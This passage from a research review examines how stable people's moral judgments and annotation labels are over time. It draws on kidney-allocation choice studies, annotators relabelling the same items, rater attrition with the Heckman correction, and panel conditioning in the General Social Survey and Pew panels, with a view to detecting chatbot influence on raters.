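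Nearly three quarters of the participants were stable on both measures or unstable on both. One would expect this even if nobody's values changed, because erratic answers lead to erratic estimates of the weights. The 153 people in the last row may have kept revising what mattered to them, or they may have had fixed priorities and applied them haphazardly. Keswani and colleagues allow for both explanations. They also report that this group's cumulative change in weights rose strongly from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74, but some rise was guaranteed because their measure adds up squared changes and can never go down.

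The split has another problem. The formula for overall model stability adds up the scores between consecutive sessions instead of averaging them, so someone who attended five sessions has four scores in the total, while someone who attended three has only two. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who attended fewer sessions were more likely to end up in an "unstable" group.

The 55 people with unstable answers and a stable model show how someone can contradict herself without changing her priorities. If she gives some weight to every consideration, the two sides will often nearly balance, and a small fluctuation can change her choice. In the logistic model, a rater with fixed weights chooses the higher-scoring patient only 86% of the time when the scores differ by 1.8, and chooses each patient half the time when the scores are equal.

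Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when the weighted scores of the two patients were close, when participants used more features, and when they took longer to decide. They conclude that instability is more than random noise, because it is related to what goes on in participants' minds. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this conclusion, since random noise of the same size on every question would also change close decisions more often than clear ones.

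### How well a model predicts unstable people

Keswani and colleagues tested how well three kinds of model could predict participants' moral choices. For one kind, they trained a small neural network for each participant to score patients, using 80% of that person's choices, and tested it on the other 20%. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When the researchers instead trained a single language model, GPT-2, on pooled choices from all participants, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 predicted every group's choices less accurately than the individual networks did.

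Part of the difference is unavoidable. If a rater chooses Patient A 86% of the time and her exceptions are random, no model can predict her choice on that pair correctly more than 86% of the time. To show that a person's values have changed since the model was trained, error would therefore have to grow with the time since training, not just be high.

It did grow for the doubly unstable group. The growth was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and not quite significant for those trained on the second. But most of this group's extra error was present almost immediately, as one would expect from noise, and only a little built up over the following days. In the regression that Keswani and colleagues report for models trained on the first session (taking its logarithms to be natural ones), the group's error was about 12 points higher than the doubly stable group's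 at the tenth comparison after training, and about 14 points higher at the 240th.

### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues call a change *legitimate* if it reflects the person's own moral thinking, for example because she has learned something, reflected on earlier cases or adopted a new value. They call it *arbitrary* if it comes from tiredness, a lapse of attention or the time of day. Developers should give a rater's latest answers more weight if they think she has reached a better view, and less if they think she was tired.

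This is hard to apply to the participants whose rules became simpler. Suppose a woman begins by weighing six features and by the fifth session looks almost only at years of life gained. She may be worn out after nearly 300 pairs of patients and have settled on a shortcut, in which case her first session is the better guide to her values. Or she may have discovered, by making so many choices, that the other features never mattered much to her, in which case her last session is the better guide. Psychologists call the second process preference construction, the idea that people partly form their preferences by choosing. She could make the same choices in either case, so collecting more of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

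Forced choices also hide indifference. Participants had to pick one of the two patients, so someone who considered them equally deserving had to pick arbitrarily and might well pick differently next time. *Moral Change or Noise?* counts such a switch as instability, though the person's view that the patients are equally deserving may be stable. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied such cases, again with kidney patients, because earlier work had concentrated on strict preferences. A rater who could answer "no preference" might be more consistent than her forced choices suggest.

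Asking people for their reasons provides information that their choices alone do not. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from Prolific about how kidneys should be allocated to patients. Two of the three patient pairs they discussed came from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that many participants changed their answers when shown these pairs again. Four of the 20 interviewees changed opinions they had expressed earlier in the interview, which Keswani and colleagues interpret as learning. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

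The interviews also revealed rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or something similar. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. If a participant in the five-session study followed a rule like this, the logistic model would have approximated it with a single weight that depended on which random patients she saw that day, so her rule could seem to change between sessions when it hadn't.

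Stated reasons also have weaknesses. At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them, and compared the answers with the weights the researchers had estimated. The mismatch was greatest for the two groups with stable answers, who relied on few features but said that many had mattered. The differences between groups were only marginally significant, and disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them. Still, the people who answered most consistently were apparently no better than others at describing how they decided.

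The distinction is even harder to apply to a rater who has been talking to a chatbot. Suppose she used to favour patients with children, and a chatbot persuades her that this is unfair to people who couldn't have any. Her new choices may be steady and her reasons clear, so the change seems legitimate by most signs. But Keswani and colleagues' distinction concerns how one person came to change, and it doesn't cover the same chatbot persuading many raters at once.

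### Two weeks, and the people who stayed

Both kidney studies lasted only days. Participants who completed all five of Keswani and colleagues' sessions did so over about 201 hours, or a little over eight days. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods. They may be right, although retest correlations for moral questionnaires are about as high after two and a half years as those for dilemmas after a week. Eight days is too short to observe the slow influence of a chatbot that someone consults occasionally, and neither study was designed to measure AI use.

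The participants were lay people judging invented patients, which seriously limits what the study can show about how doctors allocate kidneys. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues describe earlier research which suggests that nephrologists concentrate on patients' health and prefer to leave social considerations to policymakers. Nephrologists might therefore use fewer features and contradict themselves less than the participants did. The limitation matters less for research on raters, many of whom are also lay people judging invented cases for pay. But someone who has rated text for a year has had far more practice than a participant in a fifth session, so the simplification that Keswani and colleagues saw in some people could go much further in an experienced rater.

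The figures also describe only the minority who kept coming back. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, a third provided at least three valid sessions and just over one in ten provided all five. If the people who left were less consistent than those who stayed, which seems plausible if they were bored or in a hurry, the true instability is higher than 6 to 20%.

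## Paid annotators who relabel the same text, and those who leave

The dilemma and kidney studies asked people for moral judgments as part of research on moral judgment, whereas annotators are paid to label a stream of texts, using a short list of labels and someone else's instructions. *Intra-annotator agreement* is how closely an annotator's labels match their earlier labels on the same material. The few researchers who have measured it found about as much instability as in the kidney studies. Annotators also leave, sometimes because of how they label, and their departure can hide a change of views or create the appearance of one.

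### Hate speech labelled twice

Labelling hate speech is partly a moral task, since annotators must decide whether a text demeans people for who they are. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) tested how consistent such labels are over time. They recruited 30 people through Prolific who spoke German as a first language and English as a second. Each person labelled 96 texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not hateful. The researchers gave them a definition and two examples but little other guidance, because they wanted the annotators' own perspectives. Two to eight weeks later, the same people labelled the same texts again.

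Of the 28 annotators who finished both rounds, 22 passed all the attention checks. These 22 gave a text the same label both times 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance as the model stability score in the kidney study does, was 0.49. If all texts and annotators were alike, 74.5% agreement between two answers would correspond to a response stability of about 85%, close to what people showed on the controversial kidney pairs.

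Individual annotators' agreement with themselves ranged from 20% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is odd, because tossing a coin for every text would give about 50%. This annotator may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the worst texts hateful in the other, either because their standard really changed or because they clicked carelessly in one round. They would still have passed the attention checks, which were all clear-cut examples of hate speech. Mixing up the two buttons in one round can't explain the figure, because the annotator would then have failed those checks.

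Agreement was slightly higher when a text came back in the other language (76.9%) than when it came back in the same language (72.3%). The researchers had expected the opposite, because people sometimes judge moral questions differently in a foreign language. The higher agreement is weak evidence that annotators weren't just repeating remembered answers, since familiar wording should have made those answers easier to recall. Agreement also didn't fall further between two weeks and eight, though too few annotators waited that long to be certain.

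Pooling labels reduced the inconsistency between rounds but did not eliminate it. The majority verdict of the 22 annotators was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of the texts. A developer who bought the labels twice from the same people would therefore get a different majority verdict on about one text in nine.

### A check that few researchers publish

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to do four language tasks twice, two weeks apart. Annotators judged whether texts were offensive, whether they were positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

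| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with another annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

On average, annotators contradicted their own earlier labels on about a quarter of the items. They agreed with those labels only 7.5 percentage points more often than they agreed with another annotator's. Much of the apparent disagreement between people on these items therefore also appears when the same person labels an item twice. Self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5% across all 16 annotators, so the inconsistency wasn't limited to a careless few.

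The researchers picked 50 items per task that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary text would probably produce fewer contradictions. The tasks also aren't strictly comparable, because three possible labels allow more inconsistency than two. Still, judgments of offensiveness don't look less stable than judgments of logic in the table.

Abercrombie and colleagues also searched the main archive of research on language processing for papers that report intra-annotator agreement. They found 56 among more than 80,000, and over half of the 56 were about machine translation. Many of the 80,000 papers didn't need such a check, but 56 is still very few. Of those, 15 didn't make clear how long annotators had waited before relabelling, and most of the others had them relabel in the same session, when they could easily remember their answers. Two teams varied the interval, one from minutes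 to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that annotators were less consistent after longer gaps. The results of the hate speech study suggest the opposite for gaps longer than these, so it is unclear when the decline stops.

*Consistency is Key* proposes sorting items by whether annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier labels. If annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own labels, the item is a matter of perspective. If they also contradict themselves, it is ambiguous or difficult. The rarest combination, and the most relevant to AI influence, is when annotators agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels. The researchers suspect that this reflects systematic errors or a shift in values across the population, such as might follow the #MeToo movement. If the same chatbots had persuaded a pool of raters, their labels would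 show this pattern. Most would rate an item 5 in March and 4 in June, and an employer who checked only whether raters agreed with each other would miss the change.

About 9% of the items fell into this category, although nothing like #MeToo probably happened in those two weeks. To test the scheme, two postdoctoral researchers also sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they agreed poorly with each other, and their categories didn't match the agreement figures. An item's category in the scheme is therefore not enough to show a shift in values.

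The direction of the changes is more informative. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, two annotators relabelled 80 hidden repeats and kept their labels on 61 and 67 of them. The first annotator switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, as one would expect from noise. The second switched to it twice and never away, which is too few switches to show a trend. But in one group of papers, the second annotator's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10% between two batches labelled on different days. The share stayed flat within each batch, so if her standard did change, it changed between sittings.

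### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in each of two waves, a median of 23 days apart. An AI system generated six of the ideas. The seventh, the anchor item, came from a recent paper close to the participant's own field. It was the same in both waves, but participants didn't know that an idea would return.

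On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The intraclass correlation, which resembles a test-retest correlation but also falls when everybody's ratings shift together, was 0.59. From this, Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating has to change by about 4.4 points before the change is unlikely to be noise. That threshold is 1.78 standard deviations, compared with 1.62 for sacrificial dilemmas.

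These ratings don't fully support the title's claim. Individual ratings were unstable, but it isn't clear that the researchers as a group became more generous. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how unstable ratings affect an AI system trained on them. Between the waves, they tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and had it choose six ideas for each participant from the same pool as before. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged idea had gained 0.44 points over the same period. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on that idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the old one.

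Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was temporary. That conclusion is too strong, because the corrected figure has a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the whole original gain. Each participant's correction depends on two noisy ratings of a single idea, and several anchor items per person would have made it more precise. Without any anchor item, though, the researchers could not have told whether higher ratings came from better ideas or more generous raters.

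### Guidelines, feedback and tiredness

Survey researchers try to ask the same question in the same way each time, without commenting on the answers. Employers of annotators often do the opposite, because they want consistent labels more than private opinions. The annotators for *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) met every week to review their disagreements and revised the categories and guidelines as they went. This is sensible when building a dataset, but in a study of moral views, annotators might then change their labels because a colleague had persuaded them or because the rules had changed.

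Suppose the employer of the rater who judged the nurse's comforting lie issues a guideline in May that tells raters to treat any false statement to a patient's family as deception. In June, she and many of her colleagues answer 4 instead of 5. Advice from the same chatbot would also move their answers together. The date of the change helps to tell the two causes apart, because a guideline takes effect on a known day while advice works more gradually. However, a new version of a popular chatbot also arrives on a particular day. It is safer to keep the anchor items separate from the job and give them fixed instructions that ask for the rater's own view.

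Doing the work also changes how people label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues followed 25 people who looked for techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On the second attempt, the psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.28. The number hardly changed for the parents, teachers and adolescents. Annotators also became faster and more often described consequences as possible rather than certain.

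Markiewicz and colleagues interpret these changes as growing competence. They may be right, but without an answer key, a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. Everyone attended a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, and there was no comparison group that skipped the 175 in between, so the changes could come from practice, the session or seeing the same dialogues twice. For a study of AI influence, the exact cause matters less than the possibility that experienced raters change without ever talking to a chatbot about the subject.

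Tiredness is harder to identify. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers describe as autopilot. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but speed didn't predict agreement, and agreement fell most steeply after their pace had levelled off.

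The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that deadlines and tests led the students to spread out their work. A simpler explanation for the 0.98 may be that the students were sitting in the same room and talking, which would produce near-perfect agreement however tired they were. The study also measured only agreement between annotators. If one student's standard had changed while the others' stayed the same, agreement would have fallen in the same way, and only hidden repeats could have shown whose labels had changed.

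Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested their hypothesis about stress, which predicts that raters who spend a long time on distressing material will increasingly favour answers that validate a user's feelings at once and without conditions. Testing this directly requires records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which only companies have. They therefore designed an audit of models that outsiders could carry out. An auditor would give a model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly its answers offer validation. They also outline a pilot study on three versions of an openly available model to test whether these measures are reliable. They acknowledge that neither the audit nor the pilot study would show that any rater had changed.

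Their paper is more useful for its list of rival explanations. If labels drift over time, an auditor should check whether the drift disappears after accounting for the topic of the prompts, the version of the model and revisions of the rating rules. The paper also includes a calculation about shared working conditions. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the answers of raters in the same group correlate at 0.1. The 1,000 raters then provide only as much information as

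1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among the people who rate AI answers, so 0.1 is only an illustration. But a study that compares heavy and light AI users could be much less precise than its number of raters suggests.

### Why raters leave

All of these results come from people who stayed to the end. In the hate speech study 28 of 30 stayed, but in the study of four tasks only 16 of 30 did, and the larger kidney study lost an even greater share. Survey researchers call such losses *attrition*. Losing a long-serving rater is especially damaging because a replacement has no earlier answers to compare with.

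Raters leave for different reasons, which an employer's records should distinguish. Some quit, perhaps for a better job or because they have come to dislike what they have to do. Others lose their work when a vendor loses a contract, which is unrelated to any one rater's answers but can remove a whole group who shared the same conditions and perhaps the same region. Employers also dismiss raters because their answers disagree too often with quality checks.

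Quality checks can wrongly penalize raters when the questions are moral. Suppose an employer repeats ten disputed items and dismisses anyone who contradicts herself on four or more. A rater with a steady outlook who changes her answer on such items 25% of the time, as annotators did in the four-task study, has a 22% chance of being dismissed. If the employer instead compares answers with a fixed key, a rater who has changed her mind about an item in the key will look as if she has stopped paying attention.

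Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the overall verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which the same people had scored identical or similar items. In one, 136 of 683 pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, 100 annotators scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the requests.

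Part of this link may be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. An employer who dismissed the inconsistent annotators would still see the panel become stricter without anyone changing their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the employer couldn't easily make up for the loss by hiring similar people.

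### When the people who changed are the ones who leave

Suppose 50 raters answer 7 on an anchor item and another 50 answer 5, for a mean of 6.0. Before the next wave, 20 of those who answered 7 leave, and so do 5 of those who answered 5. The remaining 75 raters all repeat their answers. The mean is now

(30 × 7 + 45 × 5) / 75 = 5.8.

The panel seems to have become stricter, although each remaining rater's within-person change is zero.

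Following individuals isn't always enough, however. Suppose 20 of 100 raters come to judge the item one point more strictly and the other 80 don't change. The true mean change is −0.20. Half of the 20 then leave before the second wave, perhaps because their new answers no longer match the employer's key. Of the 90 raters who remain, 10 have changed, so the measured mean change is

−10 / 90 ≈ −0.11.

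Nearly half of the effect has disappeared, although the researcher compared every remaining rater with her own earlier answer.

In the first example, leaving depended on an answer that the researcher had already recorded. She could correct the mean by giving more weight to the remaining raters who had answered 7. In the second, leaving depended on an unrecorded change after the first wave. The ten who left may have answered exactly as the others did in March. If so, weighting by March answers would not recover the missing change.

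One cautious approach is to calculate how far the missing raters could alter the result. If none of the ten moved by more than one point, the true mean change lies between −0.20 and 0. This method makes very few assumptions, but it gives a narrow range only when few people leave. If just 37 of the 100 raters had stayed, with the same measured change of −0.11, the true mean could be anywhere between −0.67 and +0.59.

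### The Character.AI panel and the Heckman correction

A loss of that size is realistic over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Prolific participants who used Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters. The survey covered chatbot use and well-being, not moral judgments. About twelve months later, 439 people, or 37%, took part again. Nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't reach them. That left about 478 people, and 92% of them came back, so most of the loss came from turnover on the platform between 2024 and 2026, and very little from people tiring of the study.

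The people who returned differed from the full sample. The odds of returning doubled with each standard deviation increase in the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. They were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of chatbot use, and 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being. A study of AI influence on raters could have the same problem, since the heaviest users are the most important ones to keep. Asking for their chat logs might drive more of them away.

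Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by using a method named after the economist James Heckman. It has two parts. A *selection equation* first estimates each person's probability of returning from what the researchers knew about everyone at the first wave:

P(returned) = Φ(*z*),

where *z* is a weighted sum of characteristics such as age, chatbot use and completed tasks, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The researchers then calculate the *inverse Mills ratio* for each person,

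λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*),

where φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The ratio is large for people who were unlikely to return. It is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.02 for someone with a 37% chance.

The reasoning behind the ratio is that a person who returned against the odds probably had some reason that the researchers didn't record. Perhaps she found the questions interesting. If people with such reasons also differ in the outcome, those who returned will give a distorted picture. Let ρ be the correlation between the unrecorded influences on returning and the unrecorded influences on the outcome, and let σ be the standard deviation of the latter. The expected outcome among people who returned is then

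(prediction from recorded characteristics) + ρσλ.

Researchers include λ in the analysis of the outcome to estimate this extra term and separate it from the relationships they want to study. If ρ is zero, leaving was unrelated to the outcome after accounting for recorded characteristics, and no correction is needed. Zhang and colleagues estimated ρ between 0.29 and 0.37 for three measures of engagement with chatbots. If ρ is 0.3, a person who had a 37% chance of returning, and did return, would score, on average, about 0.3σ higher than expected from her recorded characteristics.

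The correction relies on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. One is that the unrecorded influences follow a joint bell curve, which would be doubtful for the 100 raters in the example above, who either moved by exactly one point or didn't move at all. Another is that the selection equation includes the right characteristics.

In practice, the researchers also need a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't directly affect the outcome. Without one, they can separate the effect of leaving from the effects of the recorded characteristics only through the curvature of λ, which is close to a straight line over much of its range. In the Character.AI study, the number of completed tasks can serve as this variable, since it strongly predicts returning and isn't among the predictors of the outcomes. It would be a poor choice for a study of raters' judgments, because experience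 with rating may change how people rate.

A bonus offered at random would work better. Suppose a researcher has two groups of 100 raters. In each, 20 raters move by −1, and 10 of those 20 would normally leave. She offers one group, chosen at random, extra money to return, and 5 of the 10 stay. The measured change is −10/90, or about −0.11, in the group without the bonus and −15/95, or about −0.16, in the group with it. Since the bonus didn't affect anyone's moral views, the difference shows that the people it brought back had changed more than those who would have returned anyway. The Heckman method extends this reasoning to people whom no bonus would have kept, but for them it relies entirely on the assumed bell curve.

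A single correction may also fail when raters leave for opposite reasons. If raters who have become stricter tend to quit while the employer dismisses those who have become more lenient, the two effects partly cancel and the estimated ρ may be near zero, even though few of the raters who changed remain. Separate selection equations for quitting and dismissal would help, provided the employer recorded why each rater left. An employer could also ask raters to label the anchor items on their last day, so that fewer answers are missing.

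## The General Social Survey: being asked again, and whether changes last

Raters who stay in a study pose a problem too, because answering a moral question once may change how they answer it next time. Some of the best evidence comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run among American adults since 1972. Its questions include whether sex before marriage is wrong, whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die.

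Until 2006, NORC questioned new people for each General Social Survey. It then began to interview each new group of about 2,000 people three times, two years apart. The first group answered in 2006, 2008 and 2010, the second in 2008, 2010 and 2012, and the last in 2010, 2012 and 2014. The last interviews took place years before ChatGPT came out, so the answers show how much people's moral opinions change without advice from chatbots.

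### Why a question can change later answers

Survey researchers have proposed several explanations for *panel conditioning*, the effect of earlier questioning on people's views or answers. One is that a survey makes people think more about a topic, as it did for the rater who became stricter about comforting lies as a result. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025), which examines whether attitude changes in panel surveys are real or a result of repeated interviewing, calls this the cognitive stimulus hypothesis.

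Being asked about an issue can also make people's opinions firmer without moving them in any direction. Someone with no view on the issue has to form an answer on the spot, and might have given a different one the next day. At the second interview, she may just recall the conclusion she reached at the first.

Other mechanisms affect what people report rather than what they think. Some respondents learn shortcuts. Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, gives the example of people who remember how many questions followed when they said they had a job, so they claim to be unemployed the next time. Others come to trust the interviewers and answer more candidly. People who had to admit to an unpopular view may give it up, or may only stop admitting to it.

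Some people also want to appear consistent, so they repeat an answer they no longer believe. They have to remember the answer to do this, and Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) examined how well people remember their survey answers after four months. *Do Response Effects Change Over Time?* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2022) groups the mechanisms of conditioning under reflection, social desirability and *satisficing*, which means making just enough effort to get through the survey.

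These mechanisms would distort a study of raters differently. In the sum used earlier for a single rating, reflection adds to A, the effect of earlier questioning. Firmer opinions reduce N, the momentary noise, so later answers look steadier than early ones. A wish to appear consistent hides C, the lasting change that researchers on AI influence want to find.

### Experienced respondents and newcomers

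A *refreshment sample* is a group of new people whom researchers recruit at a later wave and compare with people who have answered before. Both groups answer at the same time, so the news and shifts in public opinion should affect them equally. A difference between them may therefore come from earlier questioning, but it may also come from dropout, because the experienced group has already lost many of the people who were busy, bored or hard to find.

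Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, used the overlapping panels to get around this problem. The method and figures described here come from an earlier version of the analysis in Halpern-Manners's dissertation. He compared the 2008 answers of people who had joined in 2006 with those of people who had just joined. He kept only the newcomers who came back in 2010, so everyone in the comparison had stayed for at least two interviews, but in 2008 one group was answering for the second time and the other for the first. This left 1,536 experienced respondents and 1,581 newcomers.

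Halpern-Manners also checked whether different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups, judging by age, party, health and other characteristics, and found no significant differences. By 2008 the experienced group had no one aged 18 or 19, but removing people of that age from the new group did not materially change the results. He ran a falsification test, which applies a method where it should find no effect, and still concluded that conditioning was real.

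A weakness of the method is that experienced respondents gave their 2008 answers at the end of the two years in which the survey could have lost them, while newcomers gave theirs at the start of theirs. If someone in the experienced group moved house in 2007, NORC may have been unable to find her again, but it could have recruited someone else who moved that year into the new group. The experienced group would then contain fewer people whose lives had recently changed. This might help explain why its members were more likely to be the householder or the householder's spouse, but it is a less convincing explanation for differences in opinion.

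Halpern-Manners could compare the two groups on 297 items. If earlier questioning had made no difference, about 15 items would still have differed by chance at the 5% significance level, and about 3 at the 1% level. He found 35 at the 5% level and 21 at the 1% level. He then applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 10%, which left 18 items. One or two of these are probably false alarms. The table shows six of the 18.

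| Answer in 2008 | Interviewed before | First interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| Public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| Own standard of living is higher than parents' was | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| People have a right to make racist speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Divorced or widowed | 25.9% | 21.6% |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% |

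The large difference in willingness to share phone details fits the idea that people come to trust the survey. The differences in opinion are 4 to 10 percentage points, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. They are much smaller than the gaps that remained after Lyu and colleagues' intensive chatbot discussions. But ordinary chatbot use may well have smaller effects than those discussions, and researchers could then mistake conditioning for AI influence.

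The evidence that conditioning affects answers to moral questions is thin. The item on sex before marriage was only just significant after the correction. But conditioning may also have affected items that weren't significant. With about 1,550 people in each group, chance can produce a difference of up to 3.5 points on an evenly divided question, so smaller effects were easy to miss, especially on questions that NORC asked only part of the sample.

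Comparing returning respondents with a refreshment sample shows only the net effect of earlier questioning, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers therefore can't correct an individual rater's answer by subtracting the difference between the two groups.

Moral anchor items may be more vulnerable to conditioning than the GSS questions. Most adults have thought about sex before marriage long before an interviewer asks about it, but few have considered whether a nurse may tell a comforting lie about a patient's pain. In a separate experiment, Halpern-Manners questioned members of an internet panel again after either a month or a year, and found that conditioning tended to be strongest when the surveys were close together. An employer who repeats anchor items every month might therefore see larger effects than NORC did after two years.

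### The Pew experiment

With a refreshment sample, researchers compare people who joined at different times. They can avoid this difference by randomly choosing which existing members to question more often. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes such an experiment on the American Trends Panel, whose members take about two online surveys a month. In November 2019, Pew asked all members about news and media. It then randomly chose 1,000 respondents to temporarily receive no more surveys on the subject, and invited the other 10,855 to six more. In August 2020, both groups answered some of the original questions again, as did new recruits taking their first survey.

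Pew was mainly concerned that repeated questions would make people more interested in politics. However, the members who had received more surveys reported less interest. 50% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those who had received fewer. New recruits also reported discussing politics more often than the less frequently surveyed members did (24% against 18%). The experiment found no significant overall effect on party identification or voter registration.

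Pew favors the explanation that members became more honest about how little they follow politics. This is plausible, though Pew acknowledges that tired members rushing through the survey could produce the same result. The claim in Pew's subtitle that conditioning "does not contribute significant error" therefore depends on treating the seven-point drop as an improvement in accuracy. Greater honesty would still be a problem in a study that tracks individuals, because a rater who becomes more candid about her views gives a different answer without having changed her mind.

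The random assignment tested only the effect of six additional surveys about the news. Members of both groups had already answered the November questions, and many had taken other surveys for years. Those recruited in 2014 had taken an average of 58 by October 2020. To estimate the effect of a person's first survey, Pew had to compare existing members with the new recruits, and people who join a panel in an election year may differ from those who joined earlier.

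Pew also compared successive groups of recruits over several years. None of its 20 comparisons of party identification showed a significant difference, but new members were consistently less likely to be registered to vote. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits were registered, compared with 82% of those who had joined in 2014. Pew thinks the surveys may have reminded people to register.

None of these questions was about morality. Pew chose them because it considered them especially prone to conditioning, and expected deeply held beliefs, such as beliefs about God, to be less so. The GSS result on sex before marriage is weak evidence that conditioning can affect moral opinions too.

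Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Panel Conditioning*, describe similarly small effects in AmeriSpeak, an online panel run by NORC. Members twice answered questions on subjects such as immigration and gun control, almost a year apart, and their opinions became neither more extreme nor more moderate. Bilgen and Dutwin still advise caution with repeated tests of knowledge. Pew and NORC depend on such panels, so both have an interest in reassuring results.

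The GSS findings conflict with these results less than they may seem to. Halpern-Manners found conditioning in 18 of 297 items, or 6%. If that rate were typical, a study of five randomly chosen items would have a 73% chance of including no affected items. Most survey questions may well be safe to repeat, but this is weak evidence about any particular moral question, so researchers would have to test their own anchor items on newcomers.

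### What a third answer can show

If earlier questioning has no effect and a rater's judgment of the nurse falls from 5 in March to 4 in June, the rater may have changed her view for good, or she may later go back to 5. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used the three waves of the GSS panels to find out whether lasting or temporary changes are more common, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They compared two models of how a person arrives at an answer *y* at wave *t*.

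In the *active updating model*, people start from their previous answer and adjust it in the light of whatever has influenced them since, written ν:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ.

The adjustment becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so it lasts until something else changes it. The adjustment needn't be rational or even conscious. Someone might come to approve of working mothers because she read the research, or because her new friends are working mothers.

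In the *settled dispositions model*, each person has a fixed tendency U, and passing influences move her answer away from it only temporarily:

yₜ = U + νₜ.

A settled disposition isn't necessarily a strong opinion. Someone who is permanently undecided, and answers more or less at random, also fits this model.

The models make different predictions about a third wave in September. If the rater has updated her view, her June answer best predicts her next one and her March answer adds nothing, so the prediction is 4. If she has a settled disposition, the two answers are equally informative, so the prediction is their average, 4.5. She can't answer 4.5, so the models can only be tested on many people at once.

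Kiley and Vaisey combined the two models in one equation for the expected third answer:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

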